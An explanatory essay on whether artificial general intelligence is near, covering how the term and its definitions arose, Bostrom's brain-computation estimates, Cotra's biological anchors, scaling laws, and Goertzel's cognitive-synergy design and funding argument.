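# Will Artificial General Intelligence Come Soon? The Arguments and the Evidence

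## What artificial general intelligence is and how it became a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing and learning new skills. Narrow AI, by contrast, is designed for one task or a few related ones. A chess program may beat every grandmaster but be unable to summarise a letter. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives image recognition and voice transcription as examples of narrow AI, and observes that all AI systems were narrow only a few years earlier. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

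Breadth and strength are separate properties, so the terms don't form a single scale. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, takes this point from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were already general, though barely articulate. Much of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is about how much strength to require in addition to breadth.

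### From Dartmouth to the laboratories

Researchers pursued artificial general intelligence before it had that name. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers wanted machines with the full range of human intelligence. When the founders' forecasts of success within a generation failed, funders pressed the field for useful applications instead. A commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to problems in their fields, collapsed in the late 1980s. By the 1990s most researchers worked on separate problems such as speech recognition, where they could check their results and sell them. Ben Goertzel, one of the few who still pursued the original goal, told Musser that people who even talked about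 building real thinking machines were considered nutcases.

In 2001 Goertzel and other researchers, including Pei Wang and Peter Voss, were looking for a book title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, then suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say. According to Huxiu, the group settled on it in 2002 and began a series of workshops under the same name in 2006. They learned only around 2005 that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology.

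Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a different definition from Goertzel's 2007 book, in which an AGI must have some self-understanding and self-control, and must learn to solve problems unknown to it when its makers built it. Most later definitions drop both the comparison with the brain and the self-understanding, and depend only on what a system can do.

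Companies then adopted the name from the workshops. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. OpenAI's 2018 charter says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Some developers have since set goals beyond AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements. The founders of the start-up Safe Superintelligence name a safe superintelligence as their one goal and one product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company was beginning to aim beyond AGI. However, OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles dwells more on present-day concerns than the charter did, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

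### Three kinds of definition

Legg and Goertzel usually defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later definitions differ mostly in the tasks and people they specify.

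Cognitive definitions of AGI use lists of abilities drawn from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and bases its list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

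*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that when scores are added up, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system perfect in nine abilities but without any lasting memory would score 90%, though an employer might find it close to useless for many jobs. Reaching the 100% threshold still requires every ability, but intermediate scores are poor measures of the distance left. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a profile instead of a total. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then state what share of the people a system outperforms in each of ten faculties. The scheme cannot yet be fully carried out because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) are scarce.

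Morris and colleagues propose grades of AGI instead of a single threshold. Their scheme rates performance and generality separately, so a narrow system and a general one can have the same performance level.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
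| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None at the time of writing |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None; this would be superintelligence |

A system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent writers. To count as general, it must reach the standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most", but they guess that the share will be very high and less than 100%. They think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, including Legg's.

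OpenAI's charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this to their Exceptional level, two levels above where they place Legg's definition. They like its focus on results, and the market provides a rough measure of those. But some intelligent activity has no clear price, and law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. Morris and colleagues say a system can count as AGI while unused, because they judge potential rather than deployment; the charter's wording could be read either way. Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure economic value, and say that their score does not directly predict automation. OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning work, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

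### One system, several verdicts

As of late 2026, the leading models can do intellectual work that very few people can, but they still fail at some tasks an ordinary employee could handle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Within days of the release, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Yet Huxiu reports that an AI running a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in four months. Mollick, who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its November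 release, judged it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) and found that its gaps were no longer due to simple errors.

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already qualified, because generality was the essential property. Astra easily meets that standard. It should also pass the test that Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, before Astra was released. Their test requires breadth across domains and strong performance within them, but no more perfection than we expect of an individual person. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they held that earlier models had already met both a conversational standard and an expert one, which included PhD-level problem solving in several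 fields.

Astra probably does not qualify as AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. It can invent its own notation to navigate an unfamiliar environment, but according to Huxiu it discards the notation afterwards and cannot build on it in later tasks, which suggests that it would still lose marks for long-term memory. It also does not clearly meet the charter's standard. The day after the release, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) found no public evidence that Astra was superior at most economically valuable work. Astra is harder to place on the levels of Morris and colleagues, because a rating above Emerging would require comparing it with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks, and AGI Society notes that Astra has not been tested on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

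Even a system's score on a single test can depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a trigger in the company's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Some researchers would drop AGI as a goal, as in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). But it seems enough to conclude, more mildly, that "AGI has arrived" and "AGI is decades away" may both be true under their speakers' definitions, and that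 neither can be checked until the speaker gives a definition. Aguilera Briones (2026) reached a similar result in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He found that the claim that AGI had arrived met only a performance-based definition, and he left the economic definition undecided because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, so his results are better read as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

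### Four claims that need different evidence

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, people would still need to distinguish four claims that they often conflate: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that machines will surpass the human level soon after reaching it, and that someone will find AGI worth building and using. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the other three.

The case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible rests largely on argument. Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so a sceptic has to name something in them that no machine could reproduce or replace. Korinek adds the mathematical result that neural networks, the structures behind modern AI, can in theory approximate any function as closely as one likes, given sufficient resources and data. Because the result puts no limit on those resources, it supports the claim that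 AGI is possible but does not show what resources AGI would require or when it might be built.

Judging how near AGI is requires measurement. Relevant evidence includes comparisons of AI systems with people on the same tasks, the growth of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model), and expert forecasts, considered alongside how earlier forecasts turned out. A proof that AGI is possible in principle adds little, because it would have been just as valid in 1956.

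Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point," which is a reason to expect machines to go past it, but not to expect them to do so quickly. Their speed depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors, and on whether shortages of computing power or slow experiments hold that research back. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. This is a forecast by a company with a stake in the outcome, so observations of how much faster research already goes would be stronger evidence.

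Whether anyone will find AGI worth building and using depends on costs, investment, adoption and law. Korinek recommends watching deployment across the economy and prices in financial markets. Chen and colleagues object to defining AGI by profit, which they consider at most a product of intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after initial adoption, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore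 both be right.

### Reading a forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive, which people in the field call a timeline, is best stated as a set of probabilities by date. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Reporting only the 2047 date would leave out the half of the probability that lies after it, some of it perhaps on "never", and the 10% chance by 2027, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. A forecaster who shared the 2047 midpoint but gave only a 1% chance by 2027 would offer a government very different advice.

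The midpoint can also shift quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that it was 2060 only a year earlier, and that the same 2023 survey put the midpoint for the full automation of labour at 2116. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". Treating a forecast as a distribution also changes how to judge its accuracy. If machines met the survey's standard in 2035, the researchers would not simply have been wrong by twelve years, because they had given an arrival before 2047 an even chance.

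## The argument from computing power: Bostrom's brain estimates and the case for scaling

A forecast needs some measurable quantity to extrapolate, and the usual choice for AGI has been computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used it to outline a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He wrote the paper in 1997 and added four postscripts, the last of them in 2008. He doesn't set the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

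1. The human brain does the equivalent of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ simple operations a second (a one followed by 14 to 17 zeros).
2. Supercomputers will reach that range between 2004 and 2024, if their speed keeps doubling every 12 to 18 months.
3. By about 2012, neuroscientists will know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to use the same principles in software.
4. Human-level AI will lead before long to superintelligence, because AIs will help to build better AIs and will run on ever faster machines.
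5. People will want each improvement enough to pay for it.

All the dates come from the estimates of the brain, the hardware and the neuroscience, and these have fared very differently.

### Two ways to measure a brain

Bostrom gets his upper estimate by multiplying the number of signals in the brain each second by the information in each signal. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁶. Bostrom supposes that each signal contains 5 bits of information, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and he reports the result as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be far lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise, so much of the brain's activity may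 be repetition.

The lower estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started with the retina. The retina detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do much the same. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina performs about 10⁹ operations a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain.

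The estimate depends heavily on the scaling method. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, which gave him 10¹³, and later switched to volume. Foresight Institute's *HEPP Human Equivalent Processing Power* lists both of his figures beside the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, which it treats as the conservative one.

Bostrom took the retina method seriously because detecting edges is a basic task that evolution has had a long time to make efficient. The retina is therefore probably more efficient than the cortex, and scaling up from it should, if anything, overestimate the computing power needed to match the brain. But he also noted that a programmer can replace a thousand neurons with a short, efficient program only after learning what those neurons do, which researchers knew for the retina but not for the cortex. Unless they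 could work it out one module at a time, such programs could reduce the computing power needed only after somebody had built a human-equivalent machine without them.

Bostrom's 2005 postscript includes a figure well above the supposed ceiling of 10¹⁷ operations a second. The Blue Brain project, run by a Swiss institute and IBM, planned to simulate neurons in fine biological detail, and a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The 10¹⁷ estimate could still be right, because a detailed simulation may reproduce a good deal of chemistry that thinking doesn't depend on. But any estimate of the brain's computing power depends on how much of the detail matters, and nobody knew that.

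### From operations to dates

Because computing power grows exponentially, such errors have a fairly small effect on the predicted date. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which would take ten years at 12 months per doubling and fifteen years at 18 months. Bostrom points out that a further tenfold error would move the date by only three to five years.

He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The table gives the dates recalculated from that machine and date, along with the first supercomputer to pass each mark on the standard speed test.

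| Operations a second | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 12 months | Date if each takes 18 months | Bostrom's dates | First machine to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, rounded) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 | Summit, 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku, 2020 |

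Bostrom's later dates match the unrounded product rather than the 10¹⁷ he prints, and his date of 2008 is a year later than the calculation gives. Neither discrepancy affects the argument.

The hardware premise held. Between 1997 and 2018 the speed of the top machine doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of the assumed range. Individual predictions were less exact. In 2000 Bostrom expected IBM's Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second around 2005, but the machine IBM had running in October 2005 reached about a quarter of that speed. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) assumed a slower doubling time of two years and still predicted that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate before 2019. Summit reached it in June 2018. Moravec's forecast of brain-matching hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s also came true by his own measure. A graphics card that went on sale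 in 2025 cost about $2,000 and performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

This is a better record than Bostrom claimed he could offer. He thought Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of chip performance, had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He also allowed up to ten years between the first suitable supercomputer and AI researchers having access to a similar one.

### The route through neuroscience

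Bostrom proposed basing the software on the brain's principles rather than copying the brain itself. Engineers would find the brain's learning rules and the rough layout of a newborn's neural network, build a machine with both, and then teach it through sights, sounds and conversation. He gave "a wild guess" of fifteen years for neuroscience to provide the knowledge they needed.

The guess depended on the brain having few learning rules to discover. If each mental function needed its own inborn circuit, the task would be hopeless, so Bostrom collected evidence that the cortex starts out as general-purpose tissue. When researchers rerouted visual input into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, the tissue became sensitive to visual features. People who lose their sight early in life use their visual cortex to read Braille. Human ancestors also surpassed other apes in intelligence over a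 short period by evolutionary standards, which left little time to write much detailed knowledge into the genes. Some whales have larger cortices than humans do and yet no abstract language, which was awkward for this view, but Bostrom thought a few simple changes in the wiring might explain the difference. He concluded that the brain might run on as few as two or three learning rules, and that science was "not very far" from knowing them.

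Neuroscience had not provided this by 2012, and the methods behind today's AI came from elsewhere. They rely on backpropagation, a procedure that compares a network's output with the right answer and works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection to shrink the error. Bostrom had considered backpropagation but largely set it aside, because he thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". It also needed a right answer for every output, which he thought would be hard to supply outside specialised tasks.

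Both objections were reasonable in 1997 but turned out to be wrong. In 2012, the year he had guessed, three researchers in Toronto used backpropagation on two graphics cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network with about 650,000 neurons, and won the field's main competition by a wide margin. Language models then solved the shortage of right answers. They learn by predicting the next word in a text, and each prediction can be compared with the word that actually follows, so any text can be used for training.

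Still, part of the software premise held up. Bostrom contrasted the learning approach with CYC, a database to which a team had been adding facts and rules of thumb by hand for more than a decade. He expected a general learning method with a large machine and plenty of data to do better than hand-written knowledge, and it has, though he was wrong about where the method would come from.

### What Bostrom expected, and when

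In a 2008 postscript to the 1998 paper, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, though people sometimes quote the paper as predicting it. He explained that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately and that one could also outline a case against. In his 2000 paper, he had already been more cautious, arguing only that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years and that dismissing the possibility was unwarranted.

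Bostrom hedged further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the preface, he says he is not arguing that a breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict its date precisely, and he calls the development "somewhat likely" at some time this century. He also thought that the experts in a survey he had helped to run gave too little probability to very late dates. He has since moved toward earlier dates, saying in interviews in the mid-2020s that nobody can be confident it won't happen within a very short time, even a year or two.

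These statements are too vague to score as forecasts. "Less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%, and "we can't rule it out" is even less specific. The 1998 argument is best judged by its premises, and its largest gap is that it estimates the computing power needed to run a mind but not the computing power needed to produce one.

### From running a brain to training one

A newborn child has roughly the hardware of an adult brain, but needs years of learning before it can do an adult's work. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focused on this learning in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. She was still calling the report a draft when she discussed it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

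Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. Such a system would be close to AGI in practice, though it might lack some human abilities.

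Cotra's "anchors" are different answers to the question of how much computation went into training the human brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* counts six:

- The lifetime anchor is all the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use measured trends in machine learning to estimate how much data it would need.
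- The genome anchor takes the size of the model from the amount of information in human DNA.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's operations per second by 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second gives 10²⁴ operations, and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ would give 10²⁶. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, so the highest and lowest estimates are some 17 orders of magnitude apart, compared with three in Bostrom's paper.

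The neural network anchors fall in between, and they differ in how long a model must act before it gets feedback. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but may take months when it runs a research project. If each training example lasts an hour instead of a second, the same number of examples requires 3,600 times as much computation. The length of this delay is the most important uncertainty in the forecasting model, because nobody knew in 2020 whether a system could learn long tasks mainly from short ones.

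To estimate dates, Cotra assigned a probability to each anchor, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low, and projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and the most a developer would spend. Her median was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

Some readers treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit, reasoning that if blind evolution produced intelligence with that much computation, then that much must be enough. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the figure counts only the computation in animals' brains and leaves out the world they lived in. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment, which would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. The objection seems right, and it means the anchor isn't a true upper limit. It has little effect on the earlier dates, which come from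 the other anchors.

Cold Takes also drew some conclusions that need fewer assumptions. Within a decade or so, AI models would for the first time be comparable in size to the human brain. If the trends continued, even the more extreme training runs in the report would probably become affordable this century. A reader who doubted all of Cotra's probabilities could still accept that the period was unusual.

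Cotra's projections were too slow in at least one respect. For the neural network anchor with the quickest feedback, she assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the computation needed for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Progress is driven by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much computation each year, and methods improve at the measured rate, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to around 2040.

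### What a power law promises

Biological anchors rest on an analogy between brains and machines, whereas scaling laws come from measurements of the machines themselves. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They plotted each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, against the computation used to train it. The points fell close to a smooth curve as the computation varied more than a millionfold.

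The curve was a power law, in which loss is proportional to computation raised to a small negative exponent, here about −0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%, and a hundred times the computation cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of computation, about a millionfold increase.

An 11% cut in loss is a bigger improvement than it may sound. A model with a loss of 2.0 in the usual units is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. At a loss of 1.78, it is choosing among 5.9. Models learn spelling and common phrases early, so much of what remains to learn at that stage is difficult. To predict the last line of a proof or the culprit in a detective story, for example, a model has to follow the reasoning.

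In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters (adjustable connections) as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and used about as much computation, but it was trained on more than four times as much text and did better on nearly every test. They also estimated a minimum below which loss can't fall, because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word.

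Developers can use such curves to plan. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Bostrom had relied on argument to judge the return on more computing power, but by 2023 a company could estimate it before committing the money.

However, a scaling law predicts a model's loss, which doesn't directly measure how useful the model is. Separate tests are needed to show how better prediction relates to useful abilities, such as fixing a program, and some abilities improve suddenly or late. The law also doesn't show at what point a system would reach human level. Cotra's anchors were an attempt to estimate that point, and they remain the weaker half of the case.

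### Beyond larger training runs

Since about 2024, developers have found other ways to use computation to make models more capable. In one of these, reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a clean demonstration. The company took a language model that had already been trained and trained it further with rewards for correct answers, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. During this training, it also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own mistakes.

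Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. The simplest method is to have it solve a problem many times and take the most common answer, which raised the same DeepSeek model's score to about 87%. A model can also write out thousands of words of working before it replies. A model's ability therefore depends on how much computation it uses to answer, and comparing two systems means little unless both were allowed a similar amount.

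The last of these drivers is the software around the model. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Agent software runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, then the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built such a system at Princeton for repairing real programs. In *SWE-agent*, they report that GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.5% of the problems with it, compared with 1.3% when the model had to propose a repair in one go. The jump in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with different software is a more recent example.

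These methods weaken any forecast based on training compute alone. They also make progress harder to attribute. The DeepSeek result required a large base model, a training method and extra computation together, so assigning the gain to any one of them would be arbitrary.

### Whether computing power is enough

The standard objection to this argument is that computing power is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Bostrom accepted this in 1998, when he wrote that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware". His own postscripts contain the best evidence for the objection. A supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by October 2005, but Bostrom had seen no dramatic breakthrough in general AI by then or by March 2008.

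Moravec answered that progress depends on the machines AI researchers actually have. In his account, which Bostrom quotes, researchers in the mid-1960s had supercomputers worth $10 million. Funding then fell about as fast as computers got cheaper, and by the late 1980s researchers were using $10,000 workstations. For decades their programs ran at about a million operations a second, which Moravec compares to the brain of an insect. When that figure began to climb in the 1990s, machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

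Moravec's best example was chess. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he describes how programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956, which he labels "infant", to more than 2700 in 1997, the level of the world champion. He credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. By his measure, they matched Garry Kasparov with only about a thirtieth of human computing power. Moravec reconciles this with his estimate of the brain's power by supposing that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. That may be true, but he assumes it to make the estimate fit the result. The example is good evidence that more computation improves performance, but it does little to show that a machine will match people as soon as its hardware does.

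Evidence from the 2020s supports a similar split. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is over a hundred times Cotra's basic figure for a human lifetime of learning and more than Bostrom's upper estimate implies. Models of this generation and the next can do mathematics that very few people can, as Astra's FrontierMath score shows. More computation, with methods broadly like those of 2020, can therefore produce original mathematical reasoning.

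But AI models trained with a lifetime's worth of computation still lack some of the abilities a person gains over a lifetime. Astra still can't carry its own inventions from one task to the next, and the AI running the San Francisco shop lost money. A new employee learns on the job from a few examples and remembers them, whereas today's models do most of their learning before anyone uses them, from far more text than a person could read.

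Nobody yet knows whether larger models will close this gap or whether it needs a new idea. Past progress suggests a mixture of the two. Early language models were bad at multi-step reasoning, and critics often took this for a permanent limit. Larger models helped somewhat and reinforcement learning helped a great deal, but the same reinforcement learning achieved much less on smaller models. When DeepSeek's researchers applied it directly to a model with 32 billion parameters, that model performed much worse than one they had trained to imitate their large model's solutions.

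The objection is correct, but it is a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late than it was in 2005, because researchers with more computing power can try more ideas, and can try them at the scale where they work. An optimist about scaling has to assume that more computing power will keep helping researchers find whatever is still missing, including a way for models to keep learning after training ends. We can't estimate how long that will take from a power law fitted to past models.

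## Goertzel's argument from design, effort and funding

Ben Goertzel believes that most of the ideas AGI still needs already exist. He thinks AI researchers worked out the parts of a thinking machine over several decades, and that the remaining job is to make them work together in one system. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview from the first half of 2026, he told Shapira that language models probably need to be combined with other ideas, but that "the needed ideas are already there in the historical AI field".

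Whereas Bostrom's dates depend on hardware, Goertzel's depend on how many good programmers work on the right design, and for how long.

Goertzel has been refining his own design since about 1996. His first AI company, Webmind, had a research team of 45 between 1998 and 2001. A second company, Novamente, and an open-source project, OpenCog, continued the work. Goertzel and his colleagues described the design, called CogPrime, in a book of about 900 pages. He told UX Magazine that his current system, Hyperon, is OpenCog's successor.

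### How the parts were to cooperate

All these systems centre on a shared memory, which Hyperon calls the Atomspace. It is a network in which nodes represent things, ideas and procedures, and links represent the relations between them. Several programs read from it and write to it, so each can use the others' results. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel lists the main programs: a reasoning engine for uncertain knowledge, an attention system that distributes computing power, and evolutionary learning, which varies and selects candidate solutions.

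The CogPrime book ends with an example, in which someone tells a robot or a virtual character, "Build me something surprising out of blocks." In simplified form, the parts might cooperate like this:

1. The language component turns the request into a goal: a block structure that this person doesn't expect.
2. The attention system gives more computing time to whatever is linked to the goal, such as facts about balance and memories of what the person has already seen. Items earn a kind of currency when they prove useful and pay rent to stay active.
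3. Evolutionary learning combines and alters old designs, perhaps by putting a bridge on top of a tower.
4. The reasoning engine estimates whether each new design will stand up.
5. The system builds the best candidate, watches what happens and stores the result for next time.

The fourth step uses ordinary probability. Suppose that 30% of the structures the system has built were top-heavy, that 80% of those fell, and that 40% of all its structures fell. Top-heavy structures that fell then make up 24% of the total, and other structures that fell make up 16%. Since 70% of the structures were not top-heavy, about 23% of those fell. If the system is 90% sure that a new design is top-heavy, it estimates a 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 23% chance, or about 74%, that the design will fall, and it can drop the design without building it.

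Each method has a weakness when used alone. A reasoning engine can draw so many conclusions that it never reaches a useful one, and evolutionary learning spends most of its time on bad candidates. Goertzel is betting mainly that the methods can offset one another's weaknesses, an idea he calls cognitive synergy. For example, the attention system narrows the reasoning engine's search, and the reasoning engine rules out candidates that evolutionary learning would waste time testing.

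The same bet makes progress hard to demonstrate. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that his colleagues had implemented about 40% of CogPrime, but he warned that 40% of a brain doesn't have 40% of a brain's abilities. If the system's main abilities appear only when all the parts work together, an outsider can't easily tell an unfinished design that will succeed from one that will fail.

### Ten years, if people really tried

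In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence starts to transform the world faster than people can follow. Around that time he also gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He told Shapira he had meant that people should be trying. A forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, may attract the people and money that would bring it about. This also gives researchers who need funding a reason to name an early date. Goertzel complained in 2010 that investors who read Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 would probably start worrying about it around 2025.

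A conditional forecast like this is hard to refute, because a missed date may only mean that the effort never came and the ten years never began. Goertzel did not always keep to the condition. At a conference covered by The New Atlantis (2009), he recalled his 2006 talk and said he had just seven years left. He may have been joking, but the countdown makes sense only if the ten years had already started.

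To test the claim, we need to know in advance what counts as really trying. Goertzel specified this in 2010 with a budget for 33 people, most of them experienced programmers. At $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with hardware and an office. He bet that five years of work, costing $25 million, would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with the general abilities of a small child, which the team could then teach. He allowed for anything from three to eight years.

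He came close to having such a sum in 2017, when SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. He had founded the organisation to provide decentralised infrastructure for AGI. Eight years later, it had not built an AGI toddler. However, it had put much of its effort into an online marketplace for AI services, so Goertzel can still say that nobody has funded the project he specified.

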